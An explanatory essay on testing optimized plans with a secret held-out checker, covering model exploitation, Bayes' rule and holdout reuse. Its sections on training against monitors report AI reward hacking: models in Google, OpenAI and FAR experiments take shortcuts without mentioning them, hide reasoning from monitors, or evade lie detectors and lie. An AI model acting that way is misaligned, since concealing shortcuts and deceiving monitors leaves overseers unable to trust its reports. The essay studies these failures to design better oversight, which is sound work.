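# Secret held-out models as a single final check on optimized plans

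## Why a plan needs a check that its search never saw

Planning by search means trying out many plans on a model before carrying out any of them. An engineer runs hundreds of designs through a simulator before anyone pours concrete, and a robot's software predicts where thousands of possible movements would leave its arm before the arm moves. The model, called a *world model*, predicts what will happen if someone carries out a given plan. The *searcher*, which may be a person, an algorithm or an AI system, looks for a plan whose predicted results are good.

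World models contain errors, and a search tends to find them. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. The second case is *model exploitation*, and the result is a *bad plan*, one that would fail or cause harm in reality, whatever the models predict.

One safeguard is to let the searcher query one world model, the *search model*, any number of times, but to test the final plan with a *checker* that the searcher cannot access. The checker is either another world model or a real test, and its result determines whether the plan goes ahead. Statisticians similarly set aside part of their data to test a formula that they fitted to the rest.

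### The procedure

The searcher starts with only the search model and may use any method on it, such as random trial, step-by-step improvement, or a language model that drafts and redrafts. It then freezes one plan, committing to it in full so that nobody can change a step afterwards. It sends the frozen plan to the checker, which is called a *submission*. The checker runs its own prediction or test and returns either pass or fail. If the plan passes, the people in charge accept it and may carry it out; otherwise, they discard it.

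The plan is frozen before the check because a pass applies only to the plan that the checker examined, and changing even one step makes it a different plan. The checker returns only pass or fail because more detail, such as the predicted cost or the step at which the plan breaks down, would give the searcher information about the checker to optimize against. Even a "fail" reveals something about the checker, so a second submission is harder to assess than the first.

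### A small case of model exploitation

A courier firm might use routing software that works from a map of 1,000 road segments, all correct except for a bridge that collapsed in the spring. A tester who compares the whole map with the real roads will find it 99.9% accurate, and most routes drawn at random never touch the bridge. But the bridge is still the fastest way across the river on the map, so the software returns it every time someone searches for the fastest crossing.

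Now suppose instead that the map's only error is leaving out a sound bridge. Some trips take a few minutes longer, but no van ends up in the river, because the software can't choose a route that uses a road missing from its map. Search favors plans that optimistic errors make look better and passes over plans that pessimistic errors make look worse, and it does so more thoroughly the longer it runs.

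A driver who goes to look at the river before the van leaves is a checker in the sense above. A second map from a newer survey is also a checker, but a copy of the first map would not help.

Agents trained inside learned world models have also exploited the models' errors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player must survive monsters' fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the agent moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. The randomness of the network's predictions was controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imitation, but only 193 in the real game, where an agent acting at random survived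 for 210. At 1.15, the imitation was noisier and harder to exploit, and the agent averaged 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game. Ranking the agents by their scores in their own imitations would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

### Proofs about plans are proofs about models

The question matters in practice because some proposals would let an AI system act only on outputs that have passed formal verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out their common framework, which has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI system meets the specification *with respect to the world model*. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The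 specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. A proof that a sequence is harmless therefore shows only that the model predicts no harm from it. If that prediction is wrong, the sequence is dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They want world models that people can read and audit, that represent their own uncertainty, and that operators monitor at run time for signs of inaccuracy. They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, and it applies to a checker too. But they concede that engineers may be unable to build accurate enough models of things like human users or the world economy by hand. The model would then have to come from machine learning,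 and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations.

They illustrate the difficulty with a small calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps relative to the model. Then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. The courier's map is wrong about one segment in a thousand, so for a route of 20 segments the formula gives 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. That is roughly right for a route drawn at random, but the courier has no chance of arriving by the route the software actually returns. The formula is sound, but q has to hold for the steps of the plan that the search picked, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans is little evidence of the error rate on those steps.

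In practice, the searcher would have free use of the world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes proof-checking software that AI systems can call to find out whether their outputs are verifiable, "and iterate until they are". Iterating cannot make an invalid proof valid, but it also searches for a plan that passes against the world model, and that search can find any optimistic error in the model. The thesis calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" and relies on teams of human auditors to keep them sound.

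ARIA has since dropped the programme's planned machine-learning phase, because general-purpose AI models were gaining the needed skills anyway, and put its effort into a wider set of verification tools (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on such a gatekeeping workflow less likely than before. The approach still depends on the model. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The thesis keeps run-time monitoring, which compares incoming observations with the model, as a further defence. Monitoring can catch an error once the plan is under way, which is soon enough for a power grid with a backup controller but not for an irreversible step.

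### Testing the search model instead

Testing the search model thoroughly may not remove the need for a second check. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines how this approach fails for world models that a language model writes as computer programs. The programs encode the rules of a game, and a planning algorithm uses them in its search. A program is usually accepted if it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games.

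Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy. It was also right about at least 98% of the positions that the planner using it visited, yet that planner won only 40.4% of its games, against 49.5% for a planner with the true rules, over 4,800 games. The chance that N random games all miss a rule that comes up with frequency r is (1 − r)ᴺ. At 2.5%, a test of 100 games misses the rule about 8% of the time. The same test misses a rule ten times rarer 78% of the time, and that rule may still come up often in competent play.

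A second game, built by hand to isolate the flaw, comes closer to a held-out check. A faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random play-throughs, with no mismatches in 8,156 comparisons, then lost every game it played. When a held-out play-through by a trusted planner replaced one of the 2,000, the test found 4 mismatches in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the program. However, the game was designed so that a competent player always reaches the faulty region. The test also judged the model, whereas a checker judges one plan. Judging a plan is easier in one respect, because the checker only has to be right about the situations that plan leads to.

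### How good a model would have to be

Perhaps a good enough search model would leave nothing to exploit. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, show how much that would take. They work with policies, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation; a plan is a simple case. Write J(π) for the value of policy π, its expected total reward, with a subscript for the model that does the predicting. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

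J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Let T be reality and T′ the search model. Then π, the long way round, is better in reality, but π′, the bridge, scores higher in the search model. The definition concerns only how each model ranks the plans, so a map that adds an hour to every journey is harmless by this standard, while one that is off by seconds may fail if it reverses the order of two routes. The definition also applies before anyone has searched, so an exploitable model is one that *can* mislead a searcher, whether or not it has.

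Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all small variations on it. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates all the policies the same. The proof compares how each model's value changes as the policy changes. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, a step forward and a step back along that change give the two policies the definition requires. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two values rise and fall together there. Because value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, agreement in one region forces agreement everywhere.

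Restricting the search to near-optimal policies does not help, because these also contain an open region. The answer is less clear for short lists of policies. Earlier work on reward errors showed that nearly any finite list has an imperfect reward that never reverses the true order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this guarantee does not carry over to world models. However, their counterexample involves no exploitation, because every possible model ranks its three policies in the same order.

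The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, because it says nothing about size. Two policies in the wrong order may differ by an amount nobody would notice. The authors therefore add a tolerance. Call it η, and count a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than η. Let d be the largest distance between the two models' predictions for any single action in any situation, where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap at all. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ): 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. No reversal larger than η can occur as long as this horizon is at most

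H(η, d) = ½ · [(1 + η) + √((1 − η)² + 4η/d)].

This is the *safe horizon*. The bound is tight because, beyond it, some pair of models at distance d produces such a reversal. Under the formula, d must be at most 1/81, or about 1.2%, for a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total. For 100 steps and the same one-tenth tolerance, d must be at most about 0.11%.

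Those numbers are demanding, and d measures the worst case. The courier's map has a d of 1, because its prediction at the bridge has nothing in common with reality. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + η, which leaves almost no room for planning. Measuring d would also require already knowing how reality behaves everywhere. Under this definition, an imperfect checker is as exploitable as an imperfect search model, so any protection it gives comes from the fact that nobody has optimized against it.

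### Longer searches, worse plans

Theorems of this kind do not establish how often exploitation happens in working systems. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it on three published world models that learn from camera images, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost (distance from the goal), draws the next 300 around those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. The usual practice is to execute only the final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every iteration in a simulator, always from the same starting point, so they could see when a search had found a working plan and then moved to one that failed.

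DINO-WM was tested on 148 problems from Wall, a task where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations of the search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Of the 122 problems that the search had solved at some point in the first 30 iterations, the plan at iteration 30 failed 64.

Wall was among the worst cases. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. So exploitation is common in these systems but far from universal, and it can't be detected from the predicted costs.

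The same study also tested whether the model's own predictions could be used to detect failing plans. Each plan was scored in several ways, and each score was rated on how well it separated failing plans from working ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task with a robot arm. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better, with a best result of 0.63. These weak results should be expected, because the search selects plans for how successful their predicted outcomes look, so a bad plan that survives it looks as successful as a good one.

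The Wall failures were traced to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model therefore underestimated movement by half, even though its validation score was normal, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. At iteration 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. By iteration 20, only 44% was real, so the planner was choosing mostly on error. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success to 0.82.

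Stopping the search early does not solve the problem, since even the best iteration failed on 44% of the Wall problems. Replanning helps more: an agent that stopped each search after 10 iterations, and could make a second plan from wherever the first had left it, succeeded on 88% of them. But replanning requires the agent to act in the real world more than once, and it only helps if the first failure is survivable.

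These results support an outside check but don't test one, because the simulator was used only to measure the plans, not to accept or reject them. The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose works inside the search. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner's objective includes a penalty where they differ from the planned actions. This raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76. When they doubled the number of iterations, success on Wall fell to 0.65, while the two other tasks they tried held steady. One task is weak evidence, but the drop is consistent with the suspicion that a search can find ways to exploit any test it optimizes against. An outside checker can reject failing plans, but it can't recover working plans that the search discarded. If the simulator had served as a perfect checker on Wall without the penalty, it would have rejected every failing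 plan and left the agent without a plan on 61% of the problems.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

Real checkers make two kinds of error: they can pass a bad plan (a *false acceptance*) or fail a good one (a *false rejection*). The *false acceptance rate*, δ, is the chance that the checker passes a given bad plan chosen without knowledge of the checker. The randomness comes from whatever the searcher cannot know, such as which data went into the checker or how much noise a physical test has.

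The condition about knowledge is essential because even a checker with a very small δ will usually pass some bad plans. A searcher that could query the checker freely would look for those plans, and any it found would be certain to pass.

Suppose a checker passes 5% of bad plans (its δ) and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the search model's. Of 100 final plans like those on Wall, 61 are bad, and about 3 of them get through. The other 39 are good, and the checker rejects about 4 of them. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad plans through but rejects more good ones. A checker that rejected everything would have a δ of zero but would be useless. Where to set the threshold depends on the stakes. Losing a good plan usually wastes time and money, which is acceptable when a bad plan could do lasting harm. But false rejections also lead honest searchers to submit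 again, so a very strict checker gets used more often.

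## What passing the check once shows

The false acceptance rate δ starts from a plan that is bad and gives the chance that it passes. The people in charge face the reverse problem. They know that a plan passed, and they want to know whether it is good. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let g be the *base rate*, the share of good plans among the final plans that a search produces, and let β be the chance that the checker passes a good plan. Good plans that pass then make up gβ of all submissions, and bad plans that pass make up (1 − g)δ, so

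P(good | pass) = gβ / [gβ + (1 − g)δ].

Suppose the checker passes 95% of good plans and 2% of bad ones. If 20% of the search's final plans are good, then 1,000 submissions include 200 good plans, of which 190 pass, and 800 bad plans, of which 16 pass. A plan that passes is good with probability 190/206, or about 92%. If only 1% of the final plans are good, then 1,000 submissions include 10 good plans, nearly all of which pass, and 990 bad plans, of which about 20 pass. The probability that a passing plan is good is then only about 32%.

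| Good plans among submissions | Chance that a plan that passed is good | Chance that one submission ends in accepting a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 92% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 71% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 32% | 2.0% |

The last column can never exceed δ, however poor the search is. A single check therefore limits how often bad plans get through, even for someone who knows nothing about the search, but most of the plans that pass can still be bad. People can rely on this limit when deciding whether to run the procedure, but to judge a plan that has just passed, they need the middle column, which requires estimating g.

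The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of good divided by the chance of bad:

odds after a pass = g/(1 − g) × β/δ.

The factor β/δ is the *likelihood ratio*, here 47.5. Raising β from 95% to 100% improves the odds by about 5%, while halving δ doubles them, so a designer gains more by reducing δ. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point about language models that produce many candidate answers, where a verifier can miss some correct ones as long as its passes are reliable.

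*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) directly measures the quantity in the middle column for an olympiad mathematics system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron language models. The system's verifier accepted a proof only if all 16 of its separate judgments were favourable, and a pass ended the search on that problem. An independent jury found 23 of the 25 accepted proofs correct (92%). With so few acceptances, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The verifier was deliberately strict because a false rejection only delayed the search, while a false acceptance ended it with an invalid proof. The verifier also guided the search, so it was not a held-out checker, and the 92% applies to proofs from a search that had already been optimizing against it.

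### Harder search, weaker pass

Model exploitation lowers the base rate of working plans, so a pass is weaker evidence that a plan works, even if the searcher has learned nothing about the checker. On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, the share of working plans halved between iterations 11 and 60 of the search. If the checker in the example above had examined the plans from both iterations, about 1.6% of the passes would have been bad at iteration 11 and 5.1% at iteration 60.

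*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows a similar decline in computer programs. In its experiment, a learned verifier acted as the search model, selecting the program it scored highest from N candidates. The average true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.079 at N = 1 to a peak near N = 512, then fell to 0.104, while the verifier's scores kept rising. When programs were selected by running them instead, the true reward climbed to 0.831 at N = 2,048.

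A checker placed behind that learned verifier would therefore have received better candidates from a moderate search than from the longest one, so the length of the search affects safety as well as compute. Another option, besides limiting the search, is to rely less on the search model's ranking. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) suggests choosing among candidates partly at random when the verifier is unreliable.

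These calculations hold δ fixed as the search gets harder. That is reasonable only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the search model's, a condition that matters a great deal for estimating δ.

### Selecting with a test and optimizing against it

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used Bayes' rule to argue that validating an AI system against a detector is very different from training it against one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the wider debate, summarises his argument. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.

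Suppose 90% of a laboratory's training ideas would produce a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. The laboratory also has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change to the internal settings of a misaligned system that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

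If the laboratory added a penalty for failing the test to the training itself, training would tend to make that small change, almost every system would pass, and the chance that the result is aligned would stay near the base rate of 10%. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep the test out of training, pick an idea at random, and test the finished system, starting again with another idea if it fails. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so the first system to pass is aligned with probability 50%. This 50% follows from the assumptions, but the claim that training on the test would leave the chance near 10% is a judgment, though a reasonable one if the test is as easy to get around as MacDermott supposes.

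Both procedures use the test to get a system that passes, but their results differ greatly. Resampling keeps the Bayes result because each draw is independent of the ones before it. If three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the fourth is as likely to be good as if the laboratory had drawn it first. Resampling takes about 5.6 draws per pass in this example, but the failures don't change what kind of bad candidate turns up next.

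A directed search alters a rejected plan and tries again, and the smallest change that makes the plan pass may leave the real defect in place. Suppose that, in MacDermott's example, superficial changes can make half of the rejected candidates pass without making any bad candidate good. Bad candidates would then pass 55% of the time instead of 10%, and good ones 95% instead of 90%. A candidate that passes would be only 16% likely to be good, down from 50%. If such changes can rescue every rejected candidate, that likelihood falls to 10%, the same as without the test.

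Even blind resampling raises the chance of accepting a misaligned system. With a single draw, the laboratory accepts a misaligned system 9% of the time, an aligned one 9% of the time, and nothing 82% of the time. If it keeps drawing until a system passes, it always accepts one, and half the time that system is misaligned. Each pass is as strong evidence of alignment as before, but the risk is higher because the laboratory can no longer end up accepting nothing.

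Some tests need no protection from the search. *Odds Law* (2026) models a game in which the test is fixed first and a generator then picks the outputs most likely to pass. It calls a test robust if the likelihood ratio stays above some level greater than 1 against the worst possible generator. Sound proof checkers qualify because they reject an invalid proof however it was found. A proof that passes is still only as good as the world model it refers to. Learned models often don't qualify. A held-out learned model can still have a high likelihood ratio, but only for plans chosen without regard to its mistakes.

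It can be hard to tell from outside which process is under way. An agent that can query a verifier before committing to its claims can drop the ones that fail, which raises its pass rate even if its work hasn't improved. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the number of claims alongside the pass rate. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating AI models, instead looks for cases where the verifiers suddenly all accept while the accepted work does worse in use.

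MacDermott concedes that real validation falls between the two procedures. Engineers look at earlier scores when they choose what to try next, and what a searcher can learn from a rejection is a separate problem. MacDermott also grants that a weak test achieves little. With a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, a pass raises confidence from 1% to only about 2%.

### When it pays to use the test in the search

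A reply to MacDermott accepts the arithmetic but disputes the general advice. The odds that a system is good after it passes are the base rate odds times the likelihood ratio, and the training method affects both. Training on a test usually makes it less informative but may also produce more good systems, so training methods should be compared by the product of the two terms.

In MacDermott's example, the base rate odds of alignment are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test makes it useless, with a likelihood ratio of 1, the laboratory is still better off if training raises the base rate above 50%. If the ratio only drops to 3, the base rate has to rise from 10% to just 25% to break even. Training could also push the ratio below 1, which would be worse, because misaligned systems would then pass more often than aligned ones and a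 pass would be evidence of misalignment.

The reply gives several reasons why the base rate might rise. A test may work well on a system early in training, before the system can deceive anyone, and the goals it acquires then may persist. If so, steering the system early could do more good than testing it late, when a capable system could pass whatever its goals are. Discarding candidates also gets expensive when each one is a large training run, and a laboratory that can afford only one or two may care more about getting the first one right than about measuring it well. A laboratory with cheap trial runs can use the test to find and drop its bad ideas, then draw from a better list. According to the reply, this is better than resampling from the original list.

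Experiments support this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by the research organisation FAR, which trained language models using a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, one training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to its honest starting version, the models lied less than 25% of the time. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports an experiment in which each round consisted of running the 32 programs, out of 512, that the learned verifier rated highest, then retraining the verifier on the results. The true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306. Without retraining the verifier, it fell to 0.125.

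The same choice arises in planning. A courier firm with two maps from separate surveys could keep the newer one as a checker, or it could let the routing software use only roads that appear on both. The second option avoids the collapsed bridge from the start and yields far more usable routes, so it would be strange to forbid it. But then the firm can't use either map to check whether its route relies on a mistake that both contain, so someone has to go and look at the road.

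The reply is right that no general rule requires keeping every good signal out of the search. But it doesn't remove the need for a held-out test, because the argument depends on the new base rate, and a signal that the search has already optimized measures that rate poorly. A laboratory could use its only test in training, see every system pass, and not know whether the base rate had reached 60% or was still 10%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests dividing the available signals between training and evaluation. For a plan that nobody can undo, keeping at least one signal in reserve seems clearly worth the lost guidance.

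### When candidates fail together

MacDermott's 50% also assumes that the laboratory knows the base rate and that each candidate succeeds or fails independently. Real candidates tend to come from one source, either the same searcher using the same search model or the same group of researchers, so a flaw in one may be present in all of them. A critic of the argument objected that each failure should therefore lower the estimated base rate for the next candidate.

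Suppose, for example, that the search method is equally likely to be decent, with 20% of its plans good, or hopeless, with none good. The average base rate is 10%, as before, and the test is still right 90% of the time. If the first plan passes, there is a 50% chance that it is good. But a hopeless method fails the test more often than a decent one, so each rejection is evidence that the method is hopeless. If the first pass comes after five rejections, the chance that the plan is good is 34%. After ten rejections it is 19%, and after twenty it is about 3%.

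The strength of the evidence for the method has changed in this example, even though the method's true success rate is the same. The searcher has learned nothing from the rejections and has done nothing differently.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a related result for language models that answer mathematics problems repeatedly until an imperfect verifier accepts an answer. The smaller the share of answers that pass, the higher the expected chance that a passing answer is wrong. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 8% of passing answers are wrong when one answer in 5 passes, and about 80% are wrong when one in 40 passes. When only one in 50 passes, the verifier's mistakes alone would account for that pass rate, so there is no reason to believe any passing answer.

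Anyone who accepts a plan should therefore know how many plans from the same source the checker rejected before it. Reporting only that the plan passed omits a number that can change the answer from 50% to 3%.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. This put training pressure on a signal that people use to detect misbehaviour. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

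During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Shortcuts did not become rarer, and features of the solutions that tend to accompany them rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on its reasoning caused the drop in discussion. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts, since a model may discover more of them in any training run.

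In the Bayes calculation, a monitor that reads the reasoning and flags every shortcut the model mentions has a false acceptance rate equal to the share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention. That share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the monitor never flags honest work, its likelihood ratio fell from about 9 to below 3. The base rate of honest work, the other factor in the reply's formula, seems to have fallen too, which would further lower the odds that work passing the monitor is honest.

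Experiments at OpenAI had produced the same pattern in coding tasks, where a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to take shortcuts without saying so. That monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, not its actions. One commenter, Josh Levy, argued that this made concealment the easiest way to satisfy the monitor, and that one with access to the code as well might have made honest work easier.

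The amount of pressure also matters. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that automated graders had seen the written reasoning of several released models during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. The company found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. These graders had scored only 1.5% of the attempts by one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood notes that OpenAI's measurements rule out a large effect but could miss a rare one, such as a model that stops mentioning a bad goal it used to mention occasionally. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* makes the general point that a test which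 barely influenced a search has not been shown to withstand one.

How far this applies to a search for plans depends on how the searcher uses the checker's answers. Training adjusts a model over a very large number of graded attempts, and each adjustment carries over to the next attempt. A single pass or fail cannot shape a plan this way, because the plan is frozen before the answer arrives. Google's result is therefore not evidence against a final check, and if anything it supports keeping the check out of the optimization.

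The Google case does apply to what the checker looks at. The model in that run could change what it wrote without changing what it did. Likewise, if a checker reads a plan's description or justification, a searcher could pass by rewording that text, whereas it would have to change the plan's steps to pass a checker that predicts the plan's effects. The case also applies almost directly when the searcher is an AI system whose developers later train it on its record of passes and failures. Even if each plan went to the checker only once, the training would adjust the searcher toward whatever the checker passes, so its next plan would no longer be chosen without knowledge of the checker.

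## What a rejection tells the searcher

A searcher whose plan fails can submit another, which may depend on the answer to the first. The false acceptance rate δ covers only plans chosen without knowledge of the checker, so it does not apply directly to the second plan. But a bare "fail" gives the searcher so little information that δ still limits the risk of the whole process. Counting the answers the searcher could have received shows why.

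### A list written in advance

Assume that the people in charge allow at most s submissions and stop at the first pass, because they then have their plan. The *transcript* is everything the searcher has learned from the checker's answers so far. A pass would have ended the process, so before submission i the transcript consists of i − 1 failures in a row, and only one transcript is possible at each stage.

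If the search model, the search method, any random choices (treated as made in advance), and everything else that could influence the searcher are fixed, then so is the first plan. So are the second plan, which the searcher would send after one failure, and all later plans up to plan s. The searcher could therefore have listed all of them before the checker examined anything. The actual process works down this list and stops early if a plan passes.

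Each bad plan on the list passes with a chance of at most δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), so the chance of accepting a bad plan is at most sδ. This holds for every set of coin flips, and therefore also on average over them. The limit is the same whether the searcher chooses each plan *adaptively*, based on the earlier answers, or ignores the answers. It also doesn't depend on the searcher's skill, because a more skilled searcher may list different plans but still lists s of them.

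The searcher learns something from each rejection. Suppose a flood has destroyed all 63 bridges on a river, but the courier firm's newer map, which serves as its checker, wrongly shows one of them as standing. The searcher doesn't know which one. Every route across the river is bad, and the first one submitted has a 1/63 chance of passing. If it fails, 62 bridges are left to try, so the next route has a 1/62 chance. After 53 failures, the chance is 1 in 10. Each rejection raises the chance that the next bad route passes, but the searcher submits that route only if all the earlier ones failed. The chance that six submissions find the map's mistake is exactly sδ, which is 6/63, or about 9.5%.

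### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, built a method for scientists on this argument. Researchers often explore a set of data, form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data, which can make a chance pattern look like a discovery. Preregistration prevents this by having them commit to their hypotheses before they collect any data, but then they can't use the data to come up with ideas. The Generic Holdout lets them explore first:

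1. Collect independent samples and split them into an exploration set and a holdout set.
2. Put the holdout set away and never look at it directly.
3. Use the exploration set in any way at all to find a plausible hypothesis.
4. Prepare a statistical test for that hypothesis, run it on the holdout set, and learn only whether the hypothesis passed.
5. Return to the exploration set after a failure, and stop once a small, fixed number k of hypotheses have passed.

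If each test passes a false hypothesis with probability at most p, the probability of confirming any false hypothesis in s tests with k acceptances is at most sᵏp. For k = 1, the bound is sp, the same as the standard correction for s hypotheses fixed in advance. A final check on a plan is an example of this case. The hypothesis is that the plan is good, the search model replaces the exploration set, and δ replaces p. Accepting several plans raises the risk faster and needs its own budget.

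The proof generalizes the list argument. Nakkiran and Błasiok first fix the exploration set and the scientist's random choices, so that each hypothesis depends only on the earlier answers. They then apply the union bound to all the hypotheses that some sequence of answers could lead to. With one acceptance, there are at most s of these hypotheses, one for each possible run of failures. Finally, they average over the exploration set and the random choices.

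A scientist could actually write the list by pretending that each hypothesis had failed, moving on to the next, and testing them all at the end. The guarantee would be the same, but the scientist would have to work out responses to failures that might never happen, without knowing how long the list should be. In a search for plans, each entry might take days of computing. Submitting one plan at a time avoids computing the later plans whenever an early one passes.

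Nakkiran and Błasiok acknowledge that the technique is not new. It closely mirrors SparseValidate, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) analysed by counting transcripts in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Nakkiran and Błasiok add a simple rule of conduct and suggest who should enforce it. A journal could keep the researchers' holdout set and answer each submitted hypothesis with a single bit, so that the researchers never handle the data used to test their hypotheses.

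### Independence at the start

The list argument fails if the searcher knows something about the checker when writing the list. If the searcher has seen a copy of the checker, even the first submission is unsafe, and no limit on resubmissions can make it safe.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, state the condition precisely for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and test them on a fixed set of tasks. The set must start out independent of the proposer's random choices, its development data and the system it starts from, and may then influence proposals only through the decisions to accept or reject earlier ones. Otherwise, the proposer can be any system using any method.

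For an AI searcher, the first half of the condition is harder to verify. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested AI agents that do machine-learning research. They kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, so an agent could only call a program that returned a result. But a language model may have memorised parts of a public dataset during its own training, and restricting what the program returns would not remove that knowledge. Bertran and colleagues found little sign of memorisation, since the agents improved gradually and did about as well on data they had never been scored on. They still recommend datasets collected after the model's training ended. A checker built from old public records carries the same risk, and its operator may have no way to measure it.

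### How failed tests combine into a false pass

An example from Nakkiran and Błasiok shows that scores are more dangerous than they look. The holdout set has n = 100 samples, each with an outcome y and d = 10,000 measurements. All of these values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so any claimed connection between the measurements and the outcome is false.

Each hypothesis is that a particular weighted sum of the measurements tends to rise with y, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The hypothesis passes if the product of y and the weighted sum, averaged over the samples, exceeds 1. For weights fixed in advance, this average is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1, away from zero, and the chance that it exceeds 1 is less than one in a quadrillion.

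The analyst first tests each measurement alone, giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. All 10,000 hypotheses fail, with scores like 0.07 or −0.11. Call the scores c₁ to c_d. The analyst then builds one last hypothesis that uses every measurement, with a weight of +1/√d where the score was positive and −1/√d where it was negative. All the contributions now point the same way, and the final score is

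(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_d|)/√d ≈ 0.8 · √(d/n).

These numbers give a score of about 8, far above the passing mark of 1. The same hypothesis would score close to zero on fresh data.

The analyst learned from each failed test which direction chance had pushed the score in this holdout set, and the last hypothesis combined all 10,000 directions. Rounding the scores would not have prevented this, because the analyst used only their signs. If each test had reported only that the hypothesis failed, the analyst would have had to guess the signs, and the last hypothesis would have had the same tiny chance of passing as any other.

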